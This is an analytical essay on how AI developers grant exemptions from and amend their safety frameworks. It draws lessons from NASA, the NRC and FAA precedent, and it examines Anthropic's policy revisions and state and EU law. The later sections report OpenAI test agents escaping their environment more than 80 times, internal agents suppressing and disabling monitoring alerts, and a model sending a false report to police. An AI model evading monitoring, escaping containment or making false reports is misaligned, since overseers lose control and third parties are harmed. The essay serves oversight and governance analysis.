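This criticism is partly right. GAO's figures do not show how many accidents the program would have prevented by acting sooner. But an accident can have several causes, and defense officials told GAO that Osprey accidents often involve both a failed part and human error. A crew that might cope with either a worn gearbox or poor training may not cope with both.

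GAO also considered human error, objecting that the program treated problems with training and maintenance staffing as outside its safety process, although the units that flew the aircraft ranked them among their main concerns. If most accidents involve human error, the program needs a broader list of safety problems. The Defense Department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026.

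### What a count is worth

A developer could object that counting exemptions is misleading. When NASA cut its waivers to about 500, Kelly reported that the shuttles would return to flight with 90% fewer known problems, but they had not become 90% safer. Reviewers had removed thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned and procedures that no longer applied. Other waivers were duplicates, and a single type of problem could produce hundreds of them. At the nuclear plants, the NRC considered only 3% of the exemptions it reviewed potentially significant.

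Exemption counts are also easy to manipulate. If a board judges its staff by the number of exemptions, staff can combine forty requests into one or decide that a requirement never applied. A rising count may even be a good sign if staff have started recording shortfalls they used to ignore.

These are good reasons not to treat the total as a measure of danger. But the obsolete waivers still did harm, because managers had to search through them to find the serious ones. Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's deputy manager, said clearing out the old paperwork would keep management focused on the real problems. NASA also needed two years to learn which waivers were obsolete, and until then it could not have known that most of the 6,000 were harmless.

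A developer can learn more from four other figures: how many exemptions affect the same route to serious harm, how many have effects that nobody can estimate, how many have passed their original end date, and how old the oldest is. For example, the 21 NRC exemptions whose effects could not be assessed deserved at least as much attention as the 143 that the NRC had found to be minor.

### An exemption register

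An exemption register is one list of all the exemptions in force, with their owners, dates and reasons. It should cover every way of excusing a model from a requirement, including findings that a rule does not apply and claims that the model is similar to an earlier one. Otherwise a team can keep an exemption off the list by giving it another name.

Most of each entry can come straight from the approved request. To show how exemptions combine, an entry also needs to state which route to harm the missing safeguard was meant to block, which other safeguards the rationale relies on, and which people or systems the substitute depends on. These three invented entries concern the same model:

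| Entry | What is missing | Why the approver accepted it | Who responds to alerts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Identity checks for the hacking functions | The monitor reviews every session. | Weekend security team | March 31 |
| 19 | A second outside test of the misuse filter | The monitor would catch what the filter misses. | Weekend security team | When the test is done |
| 22 | Review of every session by the monitor, which now samples one in five | The filter stops most attacks, and the company checks customers' identities. | Weekend security team | April 15 |

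The three entries are plausible individually but not together. Entry 22 removes the full monitoring that the other two rely on, and its justification depends on identity checks that entry 14 has suspended. All three also depend on one team that works weekends. An approver who saw entries 14 and 19 before signing entry 22 would probably notice these problems, so the request form should automatically list every exemption that affects the same route to harm.

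The combined risk should also determine who approves an exemption. In the Defense Department's system, the larger the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. If a developer applied that rule to each request separately, a junior manager could approve a large risk in ten small parts. When a request affects the same route to harm as an earlier exemption, it should go to whoever would have to approve the two as a single exemption.

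Someone outside the product teams should review the whole register, perhaps every month. The reviewer should take one route to harm at a time, assume that every exempted safeguard on it fails at once, and ask what would still stop an attacker. If nothing would, or only something untested, the developer should restore a safeguard or limit the release. This review doesn't require probabilities, so it can start as soon as the developer grants a second exemption. The NRC waited about 15 years for a tool that could measure cumulative effects. A rough review might have found the high-risk areas without fire suppression much sooner.

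If the effect of an exemption is unknown, the reviewer should treat it as significant. This will sometimes delay a harmless release, but it gives the team a reason to do the missing analysis.

A register also has to be usable. Staff should be able to read the main entries on a page or two and search them without special training. The people who operate the model should see every entry that affects their work, which the Osprey crews did not. It helps to record why each requirement exists, as the Navy's nuclear propulsion program does for every technical requirement, so that a reviewer years later can tell whether the requirement still matters and remove the entry if it doesn't. The register would also help an attacker, so the developer should restrict access to the full version.

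An AI developer has far fewer requirements than the shuttle program had, so one person could probably keep the register up to date alongside other work.

### Anthropic's reports on deviations

Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. Its regular Risk Reports describe its current safeguards. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with that description or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations". Each new report must cover those since the last one, including temporary ones, and explain how they affect the overall level of risk.

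The requirement to discuss overall risk is valuable because it makes Anthropic consider the deviations together, which NASA and the NRC did not do for years. Including temporary deviations also matters, because a safeguard that was off for two weeks and back on by the end of the quarter would be easy to forget.

But the reports are less useful than a register. Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy and might never include a series of small ones, although those are the most likely to add up unnoticed. The reports come after the fact, so an approver about to grant the second of two conflicting exemptions would get no warning from them. The policy also doesn't require a named owner or an end date for each deviation. Anthropic may keep a register with these details internally, but the policy doesn't mention one. The annual outside review covers only procedure, so it wouldn't settle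 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Because each report is compared with the previous one, a lasting deviation can also drop out of later reports. Suppose Anthropic weakens a safeguard in March and reports the change in May. The May report describes the weaker safeguard, so by August Anthropic has no new deviation to report, even if it never restores the original. It must still assess the total remaining risk each time, which gives it a chance to notice a gradual decline. It could reduce the problem further by listing each deviation in every report until it restores the original safeguard or explains why that safeguard is no longer necessary.

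Several small shortfalls can affect the same safeguard, as happened at Anthropic. The four shortfalls it listed in October 2024 all concerned its tests of what its models could do, and it judged that each posed minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests late, and in some tests it had not used basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the safety buffer that its policy called for to cover growth in ability. A late test, a result that may be too low and a missing buffer all make it more likely that a model crosses a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic was probably right that the danger was small in 2024, given what its models could do then. It also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

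A register can include only known gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revealed a large gap that appears to have been an oversight rather than an exemption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic thought this was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

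Anthropic had published its February report while the gap was still open, and the report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company now raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems.

Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its published rating. But an exemption approved in February because the biology filters covered all use of the models would have rested on a false assumption. A developer should therefore check the register against its systems. Staff can list every place where people or software can reach a model, including contractor platforms, internal tools and test environments. They can then test each one by sending a harmless request that the filter should block. If the request gets through and no entry in the register explains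 why, the developer has found a place where a safeguard is missing without approval.

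## Changing the rule instead of granting an exemption

An exemption register lists departures from the current rules, so a developer can remove an entry by changing the rule. Suppose a framework requires outside testing of every model, and the testers cannot finish before a planned release. The developer could grant that model a waiver until the test is done, or it could amend the framework to require outside testing only "where feasible". Either way, the model is released on the same day without the test, but the later effects differ.

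| | Exemption | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The one named in the request | Every later model |
| End | A date or an event | None, unless someone amends the rule again |
| Record | An unmet requirement, with reasons | A new rule, which the model meets |
| What a later auditor finds | A shortfall whose conditions can be checked | Nothing wrong |

An amendment may at least need more senior approval than an exemption. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object first.

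Developers need to revise their rules. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, but they now run code and use computers on their own. A developer that keeps granting the same exemption because a rule is bad should fix the rule. But it has an incentive to call a rule bad that is only inconvenient.

### Three changes at Anthropic

Anthropic has the longest history of such changes. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. At the same time, it published version 2.0 of its policy, which doubled the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to test more often but less thoroughly. That complaint is reasonable, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. But the three-day delay alone would justify only a slightly longer interval, so the case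 for doubling it depends on Anthropic's own account of test quality.

Anthropic changed the policy in response to three of the four shortfalls it reported that day. For instance, it replaced the fixed safety buffer, which it could not measure confidently, with informal estimates. For the fourth, tests that lacked basic techniques, it changed its practice instead and started tracking such gaps.

In a larger change, Version 2.0 also stopped requiring AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. That ability now led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3.

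Anthropic made the next important change on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. ASL-3's security requirements, which are meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers they covered. The amended text excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from taking the weights.

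Anthropic argued that the main danger ASL-3 addressed was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought a trick that defeated the model's filters was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, and that few employees could steal them. The argument is partly convincing, but a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

Anthropic did not say in its changelog whether its security would have met the old wording. There was no need to change the wording a week before the release if it would have. Otherwise, the amendment had the same effect as a waiver for Opus 4, and it also covered every later model. In March 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said the commitment added needless complexity because dangerous abilities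 do not come in neat levels.

Version 3, published on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". That implied a pause if the measures were not ready, and version 3 removed the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review published by the research organization GovAI, compared the new policy with the old one:

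| Dropped or weakened | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The implied commitment to pause | ASL-3 protections | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models |
| Security against theft by state-level attackers, now only a recommendation to the industry | Anonymous reporting for staff | A public roadmap of non-binding safety goals |
| The required case that a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work is not dangerously misaligned | Annual outside review of procedure | An effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable |

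The policy also no longer mentioned nuclear and radiological weapons or hacking, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. Hacking had only ever been an ability under assessment, not a full category.

Version 3 also replaced the AI research threshold with a much higher one, the ability to fit two years of AI progress into one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold. Opus 4.6 probably did not prompt the rewrite, since many staff had seen similar drafts for at least three months, according to Anthropic employee Drake Thomas. But the change meant that Anthropic no longer had to determine whether its models had crossed the old threshold, which it was finding hard to do.

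### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone. Its example of the ambiguity came from biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models tend to be available by the time such a study ends.

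Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it by arguing that a company knows too little about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely. He thought stricter commitments might make sense if there were broad political support for slowing AI down, but that overreaching without that support could be harmful. He also wanted to remove the pressure the old policy put on Anthropic to conclude that its models were harmless.

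Williams and Freund initially viewed the change negatively but became more favorable. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when its safeguards were not ready, but it believed this would let less careful developers take the lead. It could have kept the commitment and used an escape clause, but this would have given it an incentive to understate the risk its model added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures. Williams and Freund preferred the third option, but they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

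The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but considered the change a broken promise. He noted that Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, had once rebuked a critic for overlooking what Hubinger called "very clear" conditions for a pause. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Mowshowitz argued that the company had benefited from the impression that the commitment was firm. Thomas conceded that he and many colleagues had presented the commitment as firmer than it was, and called this poor judgment. Mowshowitz also doubted that a list of goals would push the company as hard as the threat of having to stop.

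How much protection was lost depends partly on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely, and if they were right, the main losses were trust and a possible public signal of danger. But a commitment to pause can improve safety even if no pause happens. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, because release depended on them. The new goals may not have the same effect. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. This work is useful, but neither goal would have made a company delay a model.

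### The marginal risk argument

Much of this dispute stems from the claim that a developer's safeguards matter less if its competitors have none. The narrow form of this claim is the marginal risk argument, that a model adds little danger because other models already pose the same danger. Anthropic's argument about less careful developers setting the pace was broader, since it could justify releasing even a model that added a lot of danger.

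The marginal risk argument is strongest when a competitor has published the weights of an equally capable model without safeguards. Anyone who wants help with an attack can download that model, and the competitor can't take it back. A strict filter on another developer's model may then stop few attackers while blocking many people trying to fix security flaws.

The argument gets weaker when the competitor's model is less capable, harder to obtain or likely to get better safeguards soon. A developer at the frontier is least justified in using it, because its model can do things that no other model can. The argument also applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. An attacker needs only one model, so a second unguarded model may not help much. But the risk that one company's model will sabotage that company's safety research doesn't reduce the harm that another company's model could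 do.

The argument's main weakness appears when several developers use it. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and an attacker tries all five. Each model without safeguards gives him the help he needs half the time, and each model with safeguards does so 1% of the time. If these chances are independent, his overall chance of success rises as developers drop their safeguards:

| Developers without safeguards | Attacker's chance of success | Added by the last developer to drop them |
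|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | |
| 1 | 52% | 47 points |
| 2 | 76% | 24 points |
| 3 | 88% | 12 points |
| 4 | 94% | 6 points |
| 5 | 97% | 3 points |

The fifth developer to drop its safeguards can accurately claim that its decision makes little difference. The second can't, although its decision would raise the attacker's chance by less if the models tended to fail on the same requests. The argument therefore becomes more accurate as more developers act on it, and the standard falls toward that of the least careful developer. This decline is also hard to reverse, because once all five have dropped their safeguards, a developer that restores its own reduces the attacker's chance by only 3 points, whereas all five acting together would reduce it by 92.

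### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had a clause about competitors from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Mowshowitz objected that under version 3, Anthropic can be the first to cross a dangerous threshold and still cite its competitors.

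Version 3 limits the argument from marginal risk. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies on marginal risk when the danger from the whole industry is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. Readers of its reports could then see the total danger as well as Anthropic's share.

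Anthropic also promises to delay a model in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

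One careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both promises, because Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead and not every competitor would have contained the risk. Anthropic says this situation worries it most. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision entirely to its judgment.

Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework that says OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework is stricter than that wording suggests, because it also requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done, disclose the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. But if the competitor has no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the last condition with one weak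 filter.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the result. A developer that wants to limit the marginal risk argument should allow it in only one place, under the same conditions every time.

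OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In late September 2026, four weeks after it designated Astra as Critical, it was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI does not appear to be using the rewrite to escape a requirement, since the safeguards it announced that summer were stricter than before. But that is harder for outsiders to judge because OpenAI is revising its rules while a released Critical model depends on them.

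Google takes other companies' models into account too. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks company policies, Google expects its security measures to bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. That is probably true, since a thief can target the least protected company, but Google could also use it as an excuse to wait until others act.

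*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reviews Google's latest revision, from April 2026, and judges it an improvement overall, with a tougher security standard but a thin new section on governance. This revision was the only version Google published without a press release, so an outsider who relied on company announcements would have missed it, and would miss a weaker version published the same way.

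### Telling learning from erosion

Four questions help show whether a developer changed a rule because it had learned something about the rule or just wanted to escape it. The answers for Anthropic's three changes are mixed.

| Question | October 2024: longer test interval | May 2025: insiders excluded | February 2026: version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change come before a model needed it? | No. Anthropic had already missed the deadline, which it disclosed. | Only just. Opus 4 came out eight days later. | Partly. No model had reached the highest levels, but Opus 4.6 was close to a threshold that disappeared. |
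| Did the developer cite evidence about the rule? | Yes, from its own experience of rushed tests. | It gave an argument about likely attackers but no data. | Yes, on ambiguous thresholds and unachievable security. Its points about politics and competitors concern other matters. |
| Did it also tighten anything? | Yes. It added a threshold for AI research and new internal reports. | No. | Yes. It added Risk Reports and some outside review. |
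| Did it publish a dated comparison? | It published a changelog but no marked-up text. | Yes, both. | It published a short changelog entry and a separate explanation, but no marked-up text. |

The October 2024 change looks mostly like learning. Anthropic recorded the breach before it removed the rule, and its explanation was about the quality of the tests. The May 2025 change looks most like erosion. Anthropic did document it best, which makes the loosened rule easier to criticize but doesn't make it safer.

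Anthropic made the changes in Version 3 partly because of what it had learned about the old rule and partly for strategic reasons. It had learned that it could not always tell when a model crossed a threshold, and the new reports are a sensible response. But uncertainty about thresholds is not in itself a reason to give up the duty to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic could have kept a narrower duty, such as delaying any model whose risk it judged unacceptable in its own report. It decided against this on strategic grounds, because it did not want to stop while competitors continued.

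A developer could pass all four tests without deserving to. Companies plan models many months ahead, so an amendment that seems early may be meant for a model already in training. To prevent this, a looser rule should apply only to models whose training starts after the developer publishes it. Evidence about a rule should show a problem with the rule itself, such as a required test that gives wrong results or a safeguard that does not work. A competitor's release does not count, because it shows only what the competitor did.

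If a developer loosens one rule and tightens another to compensate, both should protect against the same harm. Publishing more reports does not make up for weaker protection against theft. When a developer rewrites its rules completely, marked-up text would be unreadable, so it should instead list every old requirement, whether it was kept, and why. Williams and Freund had to work out much of this themselves.

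These tests would sometimes leave a developer bound by a bad rule when a model is nearly ready. In that case, the developer should grant the model a waiver under the old rule and amend the rule afterward. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic could have recorded that its security might not stop a skilled employee, named a substitute safeguard such as closer monitoring of access to the weights, and set an end date for the waiver. It could then have spent the summer deciding whether later models should get the same exemption.

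## Public disclosure and legal enforcement

If Anthropic had granted Opus 4 a waiver in May 2025, it could have kept it secret. By contrast, an aircraft manufacturer that wants an exemption from a US safety rule has to request it publicly, and anyone can object before the FAA decides.

### Asking in public

Under the FAA's procedural rules, a petitioner must identify the rule, how much relief it wants and why. It must explain how the exemption would benefit the public, and show either that the exemption would not reduce safety or that another measure would keep safety at least as high as the rule does. The FAA opens a docket, a numbered public file, and normally invites comments. It can skip the comments if it has good reason not to delay, for example because it has granted identical relief before. If it approves the request, it publishes its reasons and any conditions, which often include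 an end date.

Boeing used this procedure for the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of the MAX. The plane blows hot air onto the engine inlet, the ring at the front of the engine housing, to keep ice off it. The inlet was metal on older 737s but is carbon composite on the MAX. After the MAX entered service, Boeing discovered that the inlet could overheat and break off if pilots left the hot air on after flying out of icy conditions. In August 2023 the FAA warned that debris could pierce the cabin or damage the wing or tail, according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*.

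Boeing considered such an accident extremely improbable. The FAA let the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were already carrying passengers, keep flying if pilots ran the system for no more than five minutes in dry air. But the MAX 7 did not yet have FAA approval, so it had to meet every rule. The Air Current's *Boeing withdraws exemption request for 737 Max 7 inlet de-icing system* reported that Boeing applied for a temporary exemption in November 2023. Boeing argued that the MAX 7 would be as safe as the two models in service. That was probably true, but those models had the same flaw.

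The FAA published a summary of the request on December 4. *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) listed the affected rules, gave an end date of May 31, 2026, and allowed 20 days for comments. It described the possible result as "severe engine inlet cowl damage" and did not mention passengers or the instruction to pilots. A reader would have needed some engineering knowledge to see why the request mattered.

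News coverage made the danger clearer. Associated Press (2024) explained that part of the engine housing could break off in flight and that pilots could lose control of the airplane. Its story and one in the Seattle Times came out on January 5, 12 days after the comment period ended. That same day, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 over Portland. Before the blowout, the FAA had seemed likely to approve the exemption that month.

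The American Airlines pilots' union objected that safety should not depend on pilots remembering to turn off the system. Duckworth (2024), who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, wrote to the FAA on January 24, citing both news stories. She argued that a single human error could be catastrophic and that an exemption would reduce Boeing's incentive to fix the flaw. She met Boeing's chief executive the next day. On January 29 Boeing withdrew the request and said it would fix the design during certification. It told FlightGlobal, however, that it was still confident the exemption followed the FAA's established process.

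Publicity was only part of the reason. Had the panel stayed in place, the FAA might well have granted the exemption, even though the panel had nothing to do with the anti-ice system. But the public file gave critics specific terms to oppose. It showed which aircraft and rules were involved, how long the exemption would last, and that the main substitute safeguard relied on a pilot's memory. When an AI developer first reveals an exemption in a system card on release day, critics can object only after the model is out.

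The withdrawal also had drawbacks. Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 302 of the jets, had to wait longer for them, and hundreds of MAX 8s and 9s kept flying with the flaw. Because Boeing withdrew, the FAA did not have to explain publicly whether a pilot's memory was an adequate substitute.

A 20-day comment period would burden a developer that releases a model every two months. But a developer usually knows some weeks ahead that, for example, its outside testers will not finish in time, and it could publish its exemption request then.

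### California's law

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's controls. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, so the law makes those promises binding but sets hardly any minimum standards for them.

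| When the developer... | It must... |
|---|---|
| makes a material change to its framework | publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| releases a new or substantially modified model | publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework, no later than the release |
| uses its models internally | send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
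| describes its compliance | make no materially false or misleading statement, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |
| redacts a published document | describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years |

The section has no clause for exemptions that a developer discloses. Suppose a developer skips an outside test that its framework requires and says so in its system card. It has not misled anyone, but it has admitted that it did not comply with its framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The good-faith exception would not protect the developer, because it covers only what the developer said about its compliance.

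If a developer deletes a requirement from its framework the day before releasing a model that does not meet it, the developer complies with the new version and has 30 days to publish a justification. By then, customers may have been using the model for weeks. The law does not require anyone to approve the justification. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by amending the rule than by openly exempting one model from it.

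A developer could include a waiver procedure in its framework. If it followed the procedure, it could argue that it had complied with the framework even though the model had missed a requirement. The procedure would have to be strict to be useful, because SB 53 would not obviously prevent a developer from writing one that let the chief executive waive any rule for any reason.

Employees can help enforce the law by reporting hidden exemptions, which may leave no sign that an outsider could find. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's guide, notes that whistleblowers can sue their company if it retaliates against them.

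New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Under that agreement, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When Hochul signed the act, it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

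### What European regulators receive

In the EU, the regulator sees much more than the public does. A developer that signs the Code of Practice must send the AI Office its framework and Model Reports. It must also keep records of each model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment. These would presumably include a decision to release a model without a required safeguard, so an investigator could find out years later what the developer knew at the time. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

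The Code is voluntary, so a developer that departs from it can try to show in another way that it meets the AI Act. This resembles the FAA's findings of equivalent safety, except that there is no public docket.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for such a company unless it committed many violations, although a public finding of a violation might still hurt it. It is too early to judge whether the Commission's powers make developers more careful about exemptions.

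### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and over how the company tests its models. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state sue over a public nuisance, here the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly poses to anyone with an internet-connected computer. The heading does not cite SB 53, and *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists no claim under that law.

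Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and of continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. He does not name the Preparedness Framework in that passage. He uses this accusation mainly to argue that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading.

This may be easier to prove than a breach of the framework. To prove a breach, the state would have to establish what OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards meant, which critics and the company had disputed since February. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can instead compare OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight with what happened. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

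OpenAI has not accepted these claims. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices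 and give up any profits from those practices, which would probably matter more than the penalty. Vinyas considers the requested order somewhat vague. At least one suit brought by another state asks the court to stop further development until third parties have verified OpenAI's safeguards.

Other developers face similar claims. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The nonprofits cite incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

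### Exemption by category

Governments also exempt models when they decide which developers and models their rules cover. California's legislators left smaller companies out of most of SB 53. In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

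The US government's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. There are reasonable arguments for this. Outside researchers can test a published model without the developer's permission, so a government program adds less than it does for a closed one. Some open models come from universities or small companies that could not easily afford lengthy testing. The best open models also trail the best closed ones by some months, and most come from China, where a voluntary American program has little influence.

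Outsiders can test an open model only after its release, when the developer can no longer recall it and users can remove its safeguards. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, whose developer can still add a filter or shut off access. The lag of some months between closed and open models isn't much protection. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in the spring, an open one may have it by the end of the year.

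The exclusion is harder to justify for the most capable open models. "Open-weight" describes how a developer distributes a model and, like Google's label "experimental", does not indicate what the model can do. The government could limit the burden on small developers by inviting developers to submit only models above a certain level of ability, open or closed, to the program. It could justify leaving out a small open model far less capable than those it has already tested, but not one that matches the best closed model from a few months earlier.

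### The costs of disclosure

A developer that publishes its exemptions may help attackers. If it announces that nobody will review alerts on weekends until March, attackers can time their attacks for weekends. SB 53 sensibly lets developers redact details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed. A developer can also publish those details once it has fixed the weakness.

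Legal risk can discourage developers from being candid, and this is hard to prevent. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

The same lawsuit also shows the danger of withholding them. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators, and the state is using that difference against the company. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. Withholding information can therefore hurt a developer legally once an investigation starts, but most exemptions will never lead to one, so a developer that expects no investigation still has a legal reason to keep quiet.

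Legislators could change that incentive by treating an exemption as compliance if the developer declared it before release and followed a strict published procedure. They could reserve the largest penalties for exemptions that developers hide. A developer might declare a reckless exemption and claim immunity, so the protection should cover only the failure to follow the framework. People harmed by the model could still sue, and a regulator could still stop the release.

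Enforcement may also make frameworks vaguer. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing for every model violates that promise if it stops after three, while one that promises testing "as appropriate" faces little risk of enforcement. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such wording in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law is not the only cause. But it does give developers a reason to make their commitments less precise, which they can do without weakening their practices. If SB 53's duty to comply covers only OpenAI's separate document for regulators, the company could depart from the Preparedness Framework without breaking that duty, although misleading the public about either document could still bring a case like Bonta's.

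With a lawful way to grant exemptions, a developer could more safely promise exactly four weeks of testing, since it would know what to do if a tester fell ill in the third week. Regulators could then insist on precise requirements, because a minor shortfall would no longer force a developer to choose between breaking the law and delaying a release.

### What a public summary can contain

A developer can publish most of what outsiders need in order to judge an exemption without publishing the whole file.

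| Subject | Public summary | Confidential file for auditors and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Its exact wording and the version of the framework | Earlier requests for relief from the same requirement |
| Model | Its name, its version and who can use it | Technical details of the system |
| Reason | Why the model does not meet the requirement | The alternatives considered and what they would have cost |
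| Risk | The kind of harm, the estimated increase and how uncertain the estimate is | Test results that would help an attacker |
| Substitute safeguard | What it does, who tested it and when | Its settings, known gaps and the test prompts |
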